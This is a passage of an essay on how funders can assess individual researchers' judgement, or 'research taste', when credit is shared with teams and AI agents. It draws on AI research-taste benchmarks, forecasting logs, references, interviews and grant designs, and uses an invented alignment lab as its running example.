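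Agents are easier to assess than people in one respect. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training began, and could not change it after seeing the result. Chen and colleagues have 1,601 of these papers, including those for all the failures. A funder could use such a record to calculate how often an agent's proposals succeed, which is almost never possible for a human researcher.

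As agents take over the search for methods, more human judgement goes into deciding what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Mark Chen of OpenAI says he and Pachocki already spend time steering which evaluations their teams build. Someone who notices that a test misses an important kind of deception could influence the final result more than anyone who improved the score.

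But much alignment research has no reliable score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that it includes many vague tasks whose results people find hard to check. Automated research on such tasks could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A respected lead author could miss these errors too, so their approval would not show that the research is sound.

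### What OpenAI's agents decide

In its September report, OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. As evidence, it reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. Share of text is a poor measure of judgement, because choosing between two experiments may take one sentence while the code for the chosen one runs to thousands of words. A more informative figure is that, between February and July, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions were probably decisions about direction and others simple corrections, but OpenAI doesn't separate them.

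OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher had already decided that each task was worth doing, so a completed task reflects that person's judgement as well as the agent's ability. But monitoring a training run also involves judging whether an odd result is a fault or a finding. In the invented lab, the paper's main insight came from a routine check by Adeyemi that an agent might now do.

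Differences in budget make it harder to compare researchers' taste. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while the heaviest users reached $23,000. Someone with nearly ten times the budget can try many more ideas and will have more successes even with the same taste.

Outside the labs, AI systems also influence which questions people ask. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring possible directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for improvements or criticism. Within a single project, a scientist could therefore truthfully claim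 to have written the research question even though ChatGPT had suggested the area. People who work for OpenAI wrote the study, and it covers only scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his description of how they divided the work.

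It took taste to choose how to attack the problem, but no special taste to choose the problem itself, because mathematicians had wanted a proof for more than 150 years. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a much simpler version of the problem, and guided Claude to the setting where they might work in full. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge found it especially astonishing that Claude proposed how many times to repeat a step in the proof called a theta lift. That was a judgement about strategy, so Claude deserves some of the credit for taste as well as credit for technical work.

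The timeline in Alpöge's account runs from a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Alpöge praises the taste of the people at OpenAI who saw a related argument as a possible route to the Riemann hypothesis and chose to include it among their results. So the path to the proof also depended on a choice by people at a rival company. This account calls for some caution, because Claude compiled the timeline and Alpöge was paraphrasing Claude on the parts outside Alpöge's expertise.

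Alpöge's contribution could in principle be measured because the partner was an AI model. With a human partner this would be very hard, since nobody can erase a colleague's memory and repeat the project with someone else. Anthropic could start the same version of Claude from what was public in early October, without access to the proof, and pair it with several other mathematicians or let it work alone. If Claude succeeded alone, Alpöge's guidance may only have saved time. If it failed alone but succeeded with most of the others, the proof needed a good mathematician but not Alpöge in particular.

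## Can judgement be tested apart from a team's results?

A funder who wanted to compare Castro with Dufour could give both the same problem, the same budget and the same assistant to run their experiments. Neither would have better colleagues or more computing power, so any lasting difference in their results would come mainly from the experiments they chose and the conclusions they drew. Several groups have recently built tests of judgement like this. Most of the groups wanted to know whether AI models have research taste, so their tests need changes before a funder can use them to rank people.

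### TasteVal: one coder for everyone

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, released in October 2026, splits research into two roles. The Researcher, who can be a person or an AI model, describes experiments in words. The Coder, which is always the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. Nobody tells the Coder whether the Researcher is human. One AI monitor rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another sends back reports in which the Coder interprets results or suggests what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

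The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a sample task that they didn't use. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score depends equally on how well the trained model predicts text in each language. The pages include 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so someone who gives every language an equal share must repeat the Zulu pages more than four times. Deciding whether to do that or use those tokens for better pages in other languages takes judgement but no programming.

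Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by the computing power it saves:

compute multiplier = computing time the experts needed to reach a score / computing time the tested Researcher needed to reach it.

A model's multiplier compares the time the model and an expert each took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finished at a certain score after 40 hours and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. The final figure is the geometric mean of the multipliers across attempts and tasks.

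The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

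TasteVal records choices that papers leave out. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and cancelled about five of them mid-run. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely checked for this variation. If Castro and Brandt had worked through TasteVal, a funder could see when each gave up on an idea and what results they had seen by then.

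### Could TasteVal rank its own experts?

Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, but they publish only the best result for each task. Even a full table would not let readers rank the 24 experts, because they made only 24 attempts in total. An expert who did well at choosing training text can't be compared with one who did badly at defending a model against hostile prompts, since the second task may have been harder.

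Comparing the two or three people who attempted the same task is fairer, but luck affects a single attempt too much. Suppose A is truly twice as efficient as B, and luck typically doubles or halves anyone's efficiency on a single attempt. A would then beat B only 76% of the time. If both attempted all eight tasks, A would beat B overall 98% of the time. Efficiency may vary more than this, because models' multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude. If luck and fit with the task typically changed efficiency by a factor of four, A would beat B over eight tasks only 84% of the time.

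Taking the best attempt also sets the baseline above a typical expert's performance. If luck typically changes an expert's efficiency by a factor of two, the best of three equally good experts would look about 1.8 times as efficient as each of them usually is. Opus 5.5 may therefore have a larger advantage over a typical expert than its multiplier of 2.3 suggests.

A proper ranking would be expensive. Human attempts took a median of 67 hours of work and cost an average of $9,123, so testing one candidate on all eight tasks would take about 13 working weeks and $73,000. That expense might be reasonable before a grant of several million dollars, but not before a young researcher's first grant.

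Candidates would also need practice. The experiment monitor rejected about six of the best experts' proposals per attempt, compared with fewer than one for most of the newest models. Three quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for missing necessary details. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, so the experts were still learning how to instruct the Coder. Rejected proposals used no computing time, but a candidate who had never directed an AI coder might still waste effort on them.

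### Is taste the same as efficiency?

A researcher can be efficient without having the kind of taste a funder wants. The compute multiplier rewards people for reaching a known score quickly but gives no credit for going beyond the expert's best score. A cautious researcher who makes small, reliable improvements could get a higher multiplier than someone who spends 30 hours on a risky idea and then does far better than anyone else.

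Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which compares final results regardless of how long they took. Opus 5.5 scored only 1.14. When made to think longer between experiments, the older Opus 5.0 had a lower compute multiplier (2.11) but a higher performance multiplier (1.29). These differences are within the margin of error, but they illustrate how a funder's choice between two people could depend on whether speed or the final result matters more.

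The tasks also reward work that builds on existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify the methods behind official submissions. Of the experts' methods, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component. None of the human or model submissions contained an invented component. Someone whose strength is inventing new methods might have little chance to show it in 40 hours on one chip.

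Research also rarely comes with a clear score, and alignment researchers often work without one. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn created versions in which the Researcher could not see the scoring method or any scores. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Experts did not attempt these versions, so nobody knows whether the people who did best with a score would also do best without one.

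The biggest gap is that the Researcher in TasteVal doesn't choose the problem. *rTaste* (2026) gives AI agents a paper as a starting point but lets them decide what to test. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested the choice of question separately from the design of the study. They asked 19 AI models to propose studies of American politics. In blind comparisons with condensed versions of papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, PhD candidates and AI graders usually preferred the newest models' designs, but mostly found the models' questions less valuable.

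But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful concept in a field like theirs. If competent judges can't agree, a funder can't easily use their scores to compare how well candidates choose problems. The standard of comparison may also reflect more than one person's taste, because Hall is a former student of Snyder's and the article illustrates Snyder's work with a paper the two wrote together.

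### TASTE: agreement with other researchers

Choosing between proposals is much quicker than running experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models choose the same AI safety proposals as human researchers. They used Claude to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings.

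At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another who had rated the same pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues compared the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion to the views of the two people who had not taken part in it.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, with no proposal in more than ten pairs. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and rated the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

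A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had been able to discuss their ratings and the models had not. One of the test's creators confirmed this, and also that the researchers agreed more often than chance only after discussion. The 77% is also not any one researcher's score, because Baig and colleagues often had to take the rating of one proposal from one researcher and that of the other from a second.

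If a funder gave the test to a candidate who scored 77%, the 95% interval would be

0.77 ± 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 92), or about 68% to 86%.

Two candidates with scores near 77% would have to differ by about 12 points before the funder could be fairly sure that the difference wasn't chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals, so someone who misjudged one proposal could get several pairs wrong. Halving this uncertainty would take at least four times as many pairs, and researchers would first have to agree on the answers.

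A longer test would still measure agreement, which can penalise a dissenter who is right. Suppose the chosen answer is the better proposal in 75% of pairs. A researcher who always recognised the better proposal would score 75%, slightly less than the 77% estimated for ordinary researchers. Someone who only predicted colleagues' answers could score 100% while picking the worse proposal in a quarter of the pairs.

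In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued an idea's chance of being true more than its novelty. These preferences suggest that a funder looking for neglected problems would do badly to choose people whose judgements match such ratings.

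Discussion doesn't remove the danger, since it can spread mistakes as well as correct them. But the recordings from Baig and colleagues' study show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which is weak evidence about taste. In 23% they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and an experiment could settle many of these disagreements. In another 21% they valued or weighed importance, novelty and ease differently, and an experiment can't settle how much novelty is worth.

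### IdeaTaste: agreement with a field's later work

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used published research instead of opinions as the standard. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, asked them to propose new research, and compared the proposals with papers from 2026. An AI judge divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan.

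Rarer matches count for more. If a share *p* of the 2026 papers match another 2026 paper on one part of the idea, that part has a weight of −log₂ *p*. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so a matching approach counts about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

On average, the agents' proposals matched human ideas only 18% as well as the 2026 papers matched each other. But the papers had little in common, with a weighted match of 11% to 14% depending on the area. Zhong and colleagues can still compare models because each model wrote at least 300 proposals for every area and method.

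The same method would hardly work for one person. If a researcher writes ten proposals and each has a 4% chance of matching the approach of a later paper, there is a 66% chance that none will match. A researcher with twice the chance per proposal would still have no matches 43% of the time, so a funder would often see a score of zero for both.

Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to assess 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source, partly to find out whether AI proposals without a human counterpart were overlooked opportunities. The reviewers thought these proposals were less likely to succeed than AI proposals with a counterpart, scoring them 47 out of 100 compared with 54. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas were weaker, not just different.

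Other results from the same study suggest that matching is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 against an average of 38.5 for all six models. Human papers that no AI proposal resembled scored slightly higher on expected success than those with a match (72 against 69), so reviewers did not rate people's unusual ideas any lower.

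A field's later choices also depend on what researchers can get money and computing power for and what their famous colleagues work on, not only on the quality of ideas. If Ekman and an unknown student proposed equally good ideas on different problems, more people might take up Ekman's, and comparing the proposals with the field's later choices would then make Ekman look like the better judge. A correct idea that the field ignored for ten years would count as a miss during that time. *TastyBench*, which judges research by how fast papers gain citations, has the same weakness.

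### Predicting results in advance

Experiments provide a standard that doesn't depend on popularity. A researcher can predict the result of an experiment before it runs, and anyone can check the prediction afterwards. Good predictions save computing power, because nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they already know.

So far, experts have not done well at this. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether people and AI models could predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, would perform better on a set of benchmarks. In natural language processing, the study of software that works with text, the 25 experts recruited were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. An AI system trained for the task and able to look up papers was right 64.4% of the time.

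This result could mean that experts can't foresee which ideas will work, or that short descriptions leave out information they need. Either way, such questions are unlikely to help a funder rank people. With an average near 50%, few of the experts could have done much better than chance unless others did much worse.

A test of individual judgement could draw its questions from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which presents 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners, taken from papers on 724 public leaderboards. But a well-read candidate may remember which idea won and so appear to have good judgement. The pairs also come from published work, so they leave out many of the bad ideas that a researcher with taste would avoid.

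Jaffe and Sherburn instead asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 fresh experiments from TasteVal attempts, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. They divided each error by the average change between the earlier scores. If scores usually moved by 2 points from one experiment to the next, a prediction off by 1 point would count as an error of 0.5.

Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. No forecaster could get below about 0.21, because identical experiments produce different scores. The best models' error was about halfway between those two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test people this way, but it would be quick, because a forecast takes minutes, while a full TasteVal attempt takes more than a week of work.

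### What a decision log would record

A lab could collect forecasts during ordinary work by keeping a dated decision log. Before an important experiment, each member of the team would privately write down what they expected and what they would do next. Nobody could change an entry later. The invented team could have recorded its argument about the first probe like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
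|---|---|
| Decision and date | 3 March: keep improving the first probe, or drop it |
| Test | Try the probe on false answers that the model gives without being told to lie |
| What counts as success | The probe identifies at least 70% of them |
| Castro's forecast and choice | 20% chance of success; drop the probe |
| Brandt's forecast and choice | 80% chance of success; keep improving it |
| Result, added on 10 March | The probe identifies 52% |

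The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. Castro scores 0.2² = 0.04 here, and Brandt scores 0.8² = 0.64. One result proves little, but the log distinguishes between two people who have worked on exactly the same projects, which statistics based on shared papers cannot do.

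AI agents already leave similar records. Chen and colleagues studied agents that had to describe each method before testing it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment. It also became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. If the written predictions helped, keeping a log might improve people's judgement as well as measure it.

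Forecasts are easier to score than decisions. As with OpenAI's project rankings, the lab can learn whether it was right to reject an option only by sometimes running it anyway, which uses computing power. Scoring forecasts of experiments that will run in any case requires no extra runs.

Forecasting is only part of taste. Someone could perfectly predict the results of dull experiments and never propose an interesting one. The log should therefore record who suggested each experiment and which alternatives the team considered. But people may make safer suggestions if they know a future funder will see the log.

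### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose each entry in the log is a choice between two options, and the team later learns which was better. An average researcher chooses correctly 60% of the time and a good one 70%. These rates are guesses, and the calculation also treats the decisions as independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, the number of decisions needed is

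*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is the average researcher's rate and *p*₁ is the good one's. With 0.6 and 0.7, *n* is about 180. Comparing two individuals takes more, because luck affects both records.

| How often the good judge is right | Decisions needed to tell them from a known average of 60% | Decisions needed from each of two people, if the other is right 60% of the time |
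|---|---|---|
| 65% | About 740 | About 1,470 |
| 70% | About 180 | About 360 |
| 80% | About 42 | About 81 |

At one scored decision a week, 180 decisions would take about three and a half years. Decisions on the same project also tend to succeed or fail together. If they came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the researcher would need about 340 instead of 180.

Comparing two people's judgement takes fewer questions if both are asked about the same experiments. Suppose Castro is right 70% of the time and Brandt 60%, but they disagree on only one question in five, and Castro is right in three quarters of those disagreements. About 145 shared questions would then be enough, compared with about 360 each if they were asked about different experiments. Colleagues who work side by side could answer several shared questions a week.

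A funder may not need so much certainty. If half of all candidates are right 70% of the time and the other half 60%, a funder with no record of a candidate's decisions has a 50% chance of guessing which group they belong to. A record of 50 independent decisions, about a year's worth, would raise that to 77%, and a record of 12, roughly the number of problems a researcher chooses in ten years, would raise it to 64%. Within a year or two, a log could therefore give a funder useful evidence about how someone chooses experiments, but evidence about how they choose problems would still take most of a career.

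## How can a funder choose people when credit is unclear?

A funder doesn't always need to know who was responsible for a past success. Suppose A and B have produced 10 units of value together, and a grant would let them continue in the same laboratory. A, B and the equipment will all still be there, so the funder only has to estimate how much of the 10 units was due to luck.

This is a good objection to worrying about attribution, but it holds only if conditions stay similar. It works for a university researcher who keeps the same colleagues, and fairly well for someone who brings the team along to an equally good employer. It fails when someone leaves a large AI lab to work alone. In the earlier example, when each worked alone, A produced 4 units and B produced nothing, so the funder has to know whether the applicant is more like A or B.

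The objection can also fail when nobody changes labs. Suppose Ekman chose all of the invented team's problems, and a funder then gives Adeyemi a fellowship to pursue any question in the same lab. Adeyemi has the same colleagues and computers as before, but now chooses her own problems. Person-based funding exists to give researchers this freedom, so it often changes who chooses the problems, which is the condition that matters most for taste.

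| What the grant pays for | What changes | What the funder needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The same team continues its work | Very little | How much of the success was luck |
| The researcher moves with close colleagues | Employer, equipment, computing power | What the old employer supplied |
| The researcher stays but now chooses the problems | Who makes the main decision | Whether this person has chosen problems well before |
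| The researcher leaves to work alone | Colleagues, resources, management | Which decisions were this person's, and who helped with them |
| The researcher leaves to start a group | All of these, and the researcher now hires people | The same, and whether this person judges people well |

Outside funders of alignment research can rarely fund an intact team, because AI labs already pay their own teams, so they mostly have to find out what the individual candidate contributed.

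### Asking people who worked with the candidate

Former colleagues know things that publications don't record, such as who wanted to drop an experiment. Senior colleagues can compare the candidate's proposals with those of other researchers at the same career stage. Junior colleagues see how the candidate reacts to a bad result, and they would know if the candidate's best ideas had come from somebody junior.

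Most research on references concerns students. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, by the psychologists Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones. Letters weakly predicted how students would do, and generally added little to what test scores and grades already predicted. They were slightly more useful for predicting who would finish a graduate degree, which may depend more on motivation. Most of the analyses pooled only five or six studies.

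In *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?*, DeZee, Magee and Rickards examined 76 features of applicants' letters. Seven were associated with how well students did, although about four would be expected by chance. Only three remained when the researchers analysed the features together. Top students were more likely to have a letter that rated them "the best" among their peers, or one from an employer or supervisor. Letters for students at the bottom of the class were more likely to include a comment that wasn't positive. A funder may therefore want to give a lukewarm comment more weight than extensive praise.

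*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* is more encouraging. It found that PhD students whose referees had rated them more highly, on a five-point scale from "Exceptional" to "Below Average", went on to publish more first-author papers (*p* = 0.005), while faculty interview scores showed no clear relationship (*p* = 0.31). But first-author papers reflect hard work and a good supervisor as well as judgement. None of these studies measured research taste, and none tested references from junior colleagues.

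References are easy to manipulate. Candidates choose who writes for them, and people with nothing good to say often decline. *Ten simple rules for turning your qualifying exam into an NIH-style fellowship* advises applicants to give each referee a "brag sheet" of strengths and talking points, and to vary the sheets so the letters don't repeat each other. The letters may then look independent even though the candidate supplied the talking points for all of them. *Bias, Fairness, and Validity in Graduate Admissions* (Woo, LeBreton and colleagues, 2020) also describes an experiment in which candidates with inflated letters were more likely to get the job even when readers knew about the inflation.

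Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for over 20 years, explained in notes reproduced on the science blog Nintil that referees hide their candidates' faults out of fairness, because they expect the other candidates' referees to do the same. To get around this, his staff built close relationships with many shrewd scientists and talked with them constantly about young researchers. This takes years, and it favours young people whom those scientists already know.

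A funder with less time can choose some of the referees from the candidate's co-authors and ask them all about the same events. "When did Castro first want to drop the probe, and why?" is harder to answer with flattery than "How good is Castro's judgement?" Junior colleagues who have since moved elsewhere are especially useful because they have less to fear from answering honestly.

### Interviews about particular decisions

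Ordinary conversations are a poor way to choose people. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every candidate, had the highest average correlation with performance, at 0.42, while unstructured interviews averaged 0.19. Methods that sample what people do in the job tended to work better than general measures of ability or personality. Sackett and colleagues count "tell me about a time when" questions as one of these sampling methods.

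A funder could build an interview about research taste from such questions. The interviewer picks one decision, preferably from a project that went badly. The candidate explains what the options were, what the team knew at the time, who disagreed, and what result would have changed the candidate's mind. The interviewer then asks a colleague about the same decision without revealing the candidate's answers. In the invented lab, Castro might describe realising early on that the probe was only detecting the instruction to lie. If Brandt remembers Castro raising this before the team had any supporting results, the account is much more convincing. But if Brandt remembers it coming up afterwards, only dated messages could settle the disagreement, and labs rarely show those to outsiders.

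Candidates can rehearse a good story, and in hindsight they can honestly misremember a lucky guess as a reasoned one. Questions about rejected options are harder to prepare for, because a candidate who wasn't part of the decision may not know what those options were. Employees of AI labs may have signed confidentiality agreements, so a vague answer could reflect a legal duty not to say more.

Sackett and colleagues' figures cover jobs in general and may not hold for research. They also vary widely between settings. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18.

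### Narrative CVs

A narrative CV replaces the list of publications with a short account of what the candidate contributed. It can include things that author lists leave out, such as talking a colleague out of a bad experiment. The closest evidence comes from graduate school applicants' personal statements. Woo and colleagues report that these statements correlated at 0.13 with later grades and 0.09 with faculty ratings of performance, and gave committees no useful information beyond test scores. Applicants often have other people edit their statements, and some pay for help. A narrative CV has the same weakness, and a language model can now make anyone's account sound thoughtful.

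Correlations are easier to compare as the chance that the candidate with the higher score will turn out to be the better of two. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, this chance is

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π,

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

| Method | What it predicted | Correlation | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Job performance | 0.42 | 64% |
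| Work sample (a test of typical tasks) | Job performance | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | Job performance | 0.19 | 56% |
| Personal statement | Graduate school grades | 0.13 | 54% |
| Personal statement | Faculty ratings | 0.09 | 53% |

If a narrative CV worked no better than a personal statement, it would be almost worthless as a score, because it would do little better than a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time. It's more useful as a list of claims to check. If Castro and Dufour both claim credit for the decision to run the large experiment, the funder knows to ask their colleagues about it.

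The funder should score each kind of evidence separately and combine the scores with a formula chosen in advance. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) found that predictions were consistently and substantially worse when people combined the same kinds of evidence by overall impression instead of with a formula. A formula also makes it harder for one charming interview to outweigh three worrying references.

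### Small grants as a test

Some funders check whether a candidate has succeeded without their mentor. According to Nintil, the judges who choose Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators look for a "big hit" that doesn't list the mentor as an author. This check is sensible, but it can fail when a generous mentor helps with a paper and leaves their name off it.

A trial grant creates the missing evidence by paying a researcher to spend perhaps a year on a problem of their own choosing. Trial grants have no established validity figure like those for interviews, but a calculation shows the main risk. Suppose again that one researcher in five has high taste, and that a solo project succeeds 50% of the time with high taste and 10% without. A funder that continued only the successful trials would lose half the researchers with high taste. If 100 researchers each had two projects, continuing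 those with at least one success would keep 15 of the 20 with high taste, but also about 15 of the 80 without it.

The funder can reduce these errors by examining a researcher's decisions as well as the results. Someone who quickly found out why an idea couldn't work and stopped may be a better choice than someone whose safe project succeeded. Researchers who have just changed employers also need time, since inventors' past records predicted little about their output immediately after such a move.

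Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending those that show no early promise. But the model treats the supply of projects as fixed, while researchers who expect an early review may never propose a slow, ambitious project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute deals with this by making its first review lenient. Reviewers mainly check that investigators have taken on new and uncertain work.

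Candidates can also game a trial by bringing an almost finished idea from their old lab, or by relying on former colleagues' advice. The funder should ask when the idea began and who has commented on it. Advice from former colleagues isn't a problem if the candidate will still have it under the larger grant.

### Who does the work under a personal grant?

A grant to one person usually pays for several. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) linked payroll records from 72 US university campuses to biomedical papers and National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants. It grouped employees by the principal investigator (the scientist officially in charge) whose grants paid them. Employees accounted for 68% of direct spending. The average group had about nine employees in a year, though their time on the grants added up to about two full-time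 jobs.

Each additional $100,000 was associated with about 0.8 more papers by people in the group, over half of them in the third year after the money arrived. Only about 0.12 more papers acknowledged the investigator's grants. The largest increase was in papers without the investigator as an author. The extra money had little effect on quality, as measured by citations.

Sattari and colleagues compared each group with itself over time, so lasting differences between investigators can't explain the result. But NIH did not assign the money at random, and it may have favoured groups that were about to do well anyway. The 0.8 figure also includes papers that had nothing to do with the grant's project, and some that employees published after leaving.

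The study gives a person-based funder reason to assess how well a candidate chooses and supports other people. It also complicates any later review of the grant. Counting only papers that acknowledge the grant would miss about 85% of the estimated increase, but crediting the investigator with all of it would ignore the people who wrote the papers.

### Choosing a team or an institute

If the money will support a team anyway, the funder can choose the team and let its members divide the credit. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is trying this. The Scientist reported that NSF announced its Tech Labs initiative on 12 December 2025 as a departure from grants to individual researchers, though not a replacement for them. NSF has since renamed the programme X-Labs and committed $1.5 billion to it.

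A team first submits a proposal of up to eight pages to NSF, which invites the best teams to give an oral presentation. At both stages, reviewers weigh the team's qualifications and structure about as heavily as its mission. The winners get up to $1.5 million for a preparatory Phase 0 of 9 to 12 months. NSF then decides which of them go on to Phase 1, which lasts two to three years and pays up to $50 million a year as teams reach agreed milestones.

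Several rules keep a team together and in control of its own research. Key staff must work for the lab full-time by the start of Phase 1, and the lab needs NSF's approval to replace any of them. The lab must control its own budget, hiring and research direction without needing a parent institution's permission, and it should make decisions "in days not weeks". An outsider would therefore find it easier to see where a decision came from than in a company where a research director can take away a team's computing power.

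Attribution still matters under these rules. Reviewers of written proposals consider whether the key staff have a record of success, and most of that success probably came from work on other teams. NSF also lets people from different organisations form a new team, so some teams will lack the shared knowledge that makes established partners valuable. Phase 0 works like a trial grant, but its compulsory tasks are mostly plans for governance, budgets and intellectual property. It will show whether a team is organised, but not necessarily whether it has good research taste.

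NSF plans to test what it calls an "experimental hypothesis" that independent full-time teams will develop breakthrough technologies faster. In December 2026, it announced that it intends to fund seven Phase 0 teams in scientific instrumentation, the first of the programme's five topics. One team, Theia Labs, aims to map proteins and sugars inside tissues. AIP reported that NSF had originally expected to select teams in the first half of the year. NSF (2026) plans to start Phase 1 of the second topic, quantum systems, in September 2027. There are no research results yet to test the hypothesis.

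A funder who funds an institute lets its director choose the people, and the director can watch them work for months before giving them more freedom. The funder mainly has to judge how well the director picks people. A director may have hired fifty researchers, a much larger sample than the dozen problems a researcher chooses in ten years. But a famous institute attracts strong applicants whoever runs it, so the director's record also depends partly on the institute's reputation.

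### A researcher leaves an AI lab

Suppose Dufour leaves the invented lab and asks an outside funder for three years of funding to start a small alignment group. Dufour shares credit for three well-known papers, including the one on detecting false answers.

The funder should begin by comparing the three papers' author lists. Suppose, as before, that one researcher in five has high taste, and that a team's project succeeds 50% of the time if at least one member has it and 10% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the authors had no failed projects. If the same five people wrote all three papers, the chance that Dufour has high taste is about 30%. If Dufour had four new co-authors each time, it is about 45%. Neither figure alone would justify a large grant, so the funder needs to talk to people.

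| What to ask | Whom to ask | Answer that should change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed each paper's question, and what else did Dufour propose at the time? | Dufour and Ekman, separately | Ekman chose all three: start with a trial grant in which Dufour picks the problem |
| Which of Dufour's ideas did the lab refuse or abandon? | Dufour and a former manager | Several later worked elsewhere: the case for Dufour is stronger than the papers suggest |
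| What did Dufour expect before the large experiment ran? | Adeyemi, who saw the odd failure first | Dufour expected a different result: treat that paper as evidence of skill or luck |
| Who talked Dufour out of bad ideas? | Castro and Brandt | It was usually Castro: fund the two together, or pay for Castro's advice |
| How much computing power and private code did the work need? | An engineer who has left the lab | The next project needs as much: pay for it, find a host, or ask for a smaller project |
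| Would you join a project that Dufour had chosen? | Junior colleagues who now work elsewhere | Several wouldn't, for similar reasons: don't fund a group, but consider funding Dufour alone |

One bad answer shouldn't settle the matter, because Ekman may be annoyed about losing Dufour, and Castro may be planning to apply to the same funder. Agreement between people with different interests is more convincing, especially if Brandt, who lost an argument on the project, still praises Dufour's judgement. If the lab forbids its staff to answer, the funder shouldn't hold that against Dufour.

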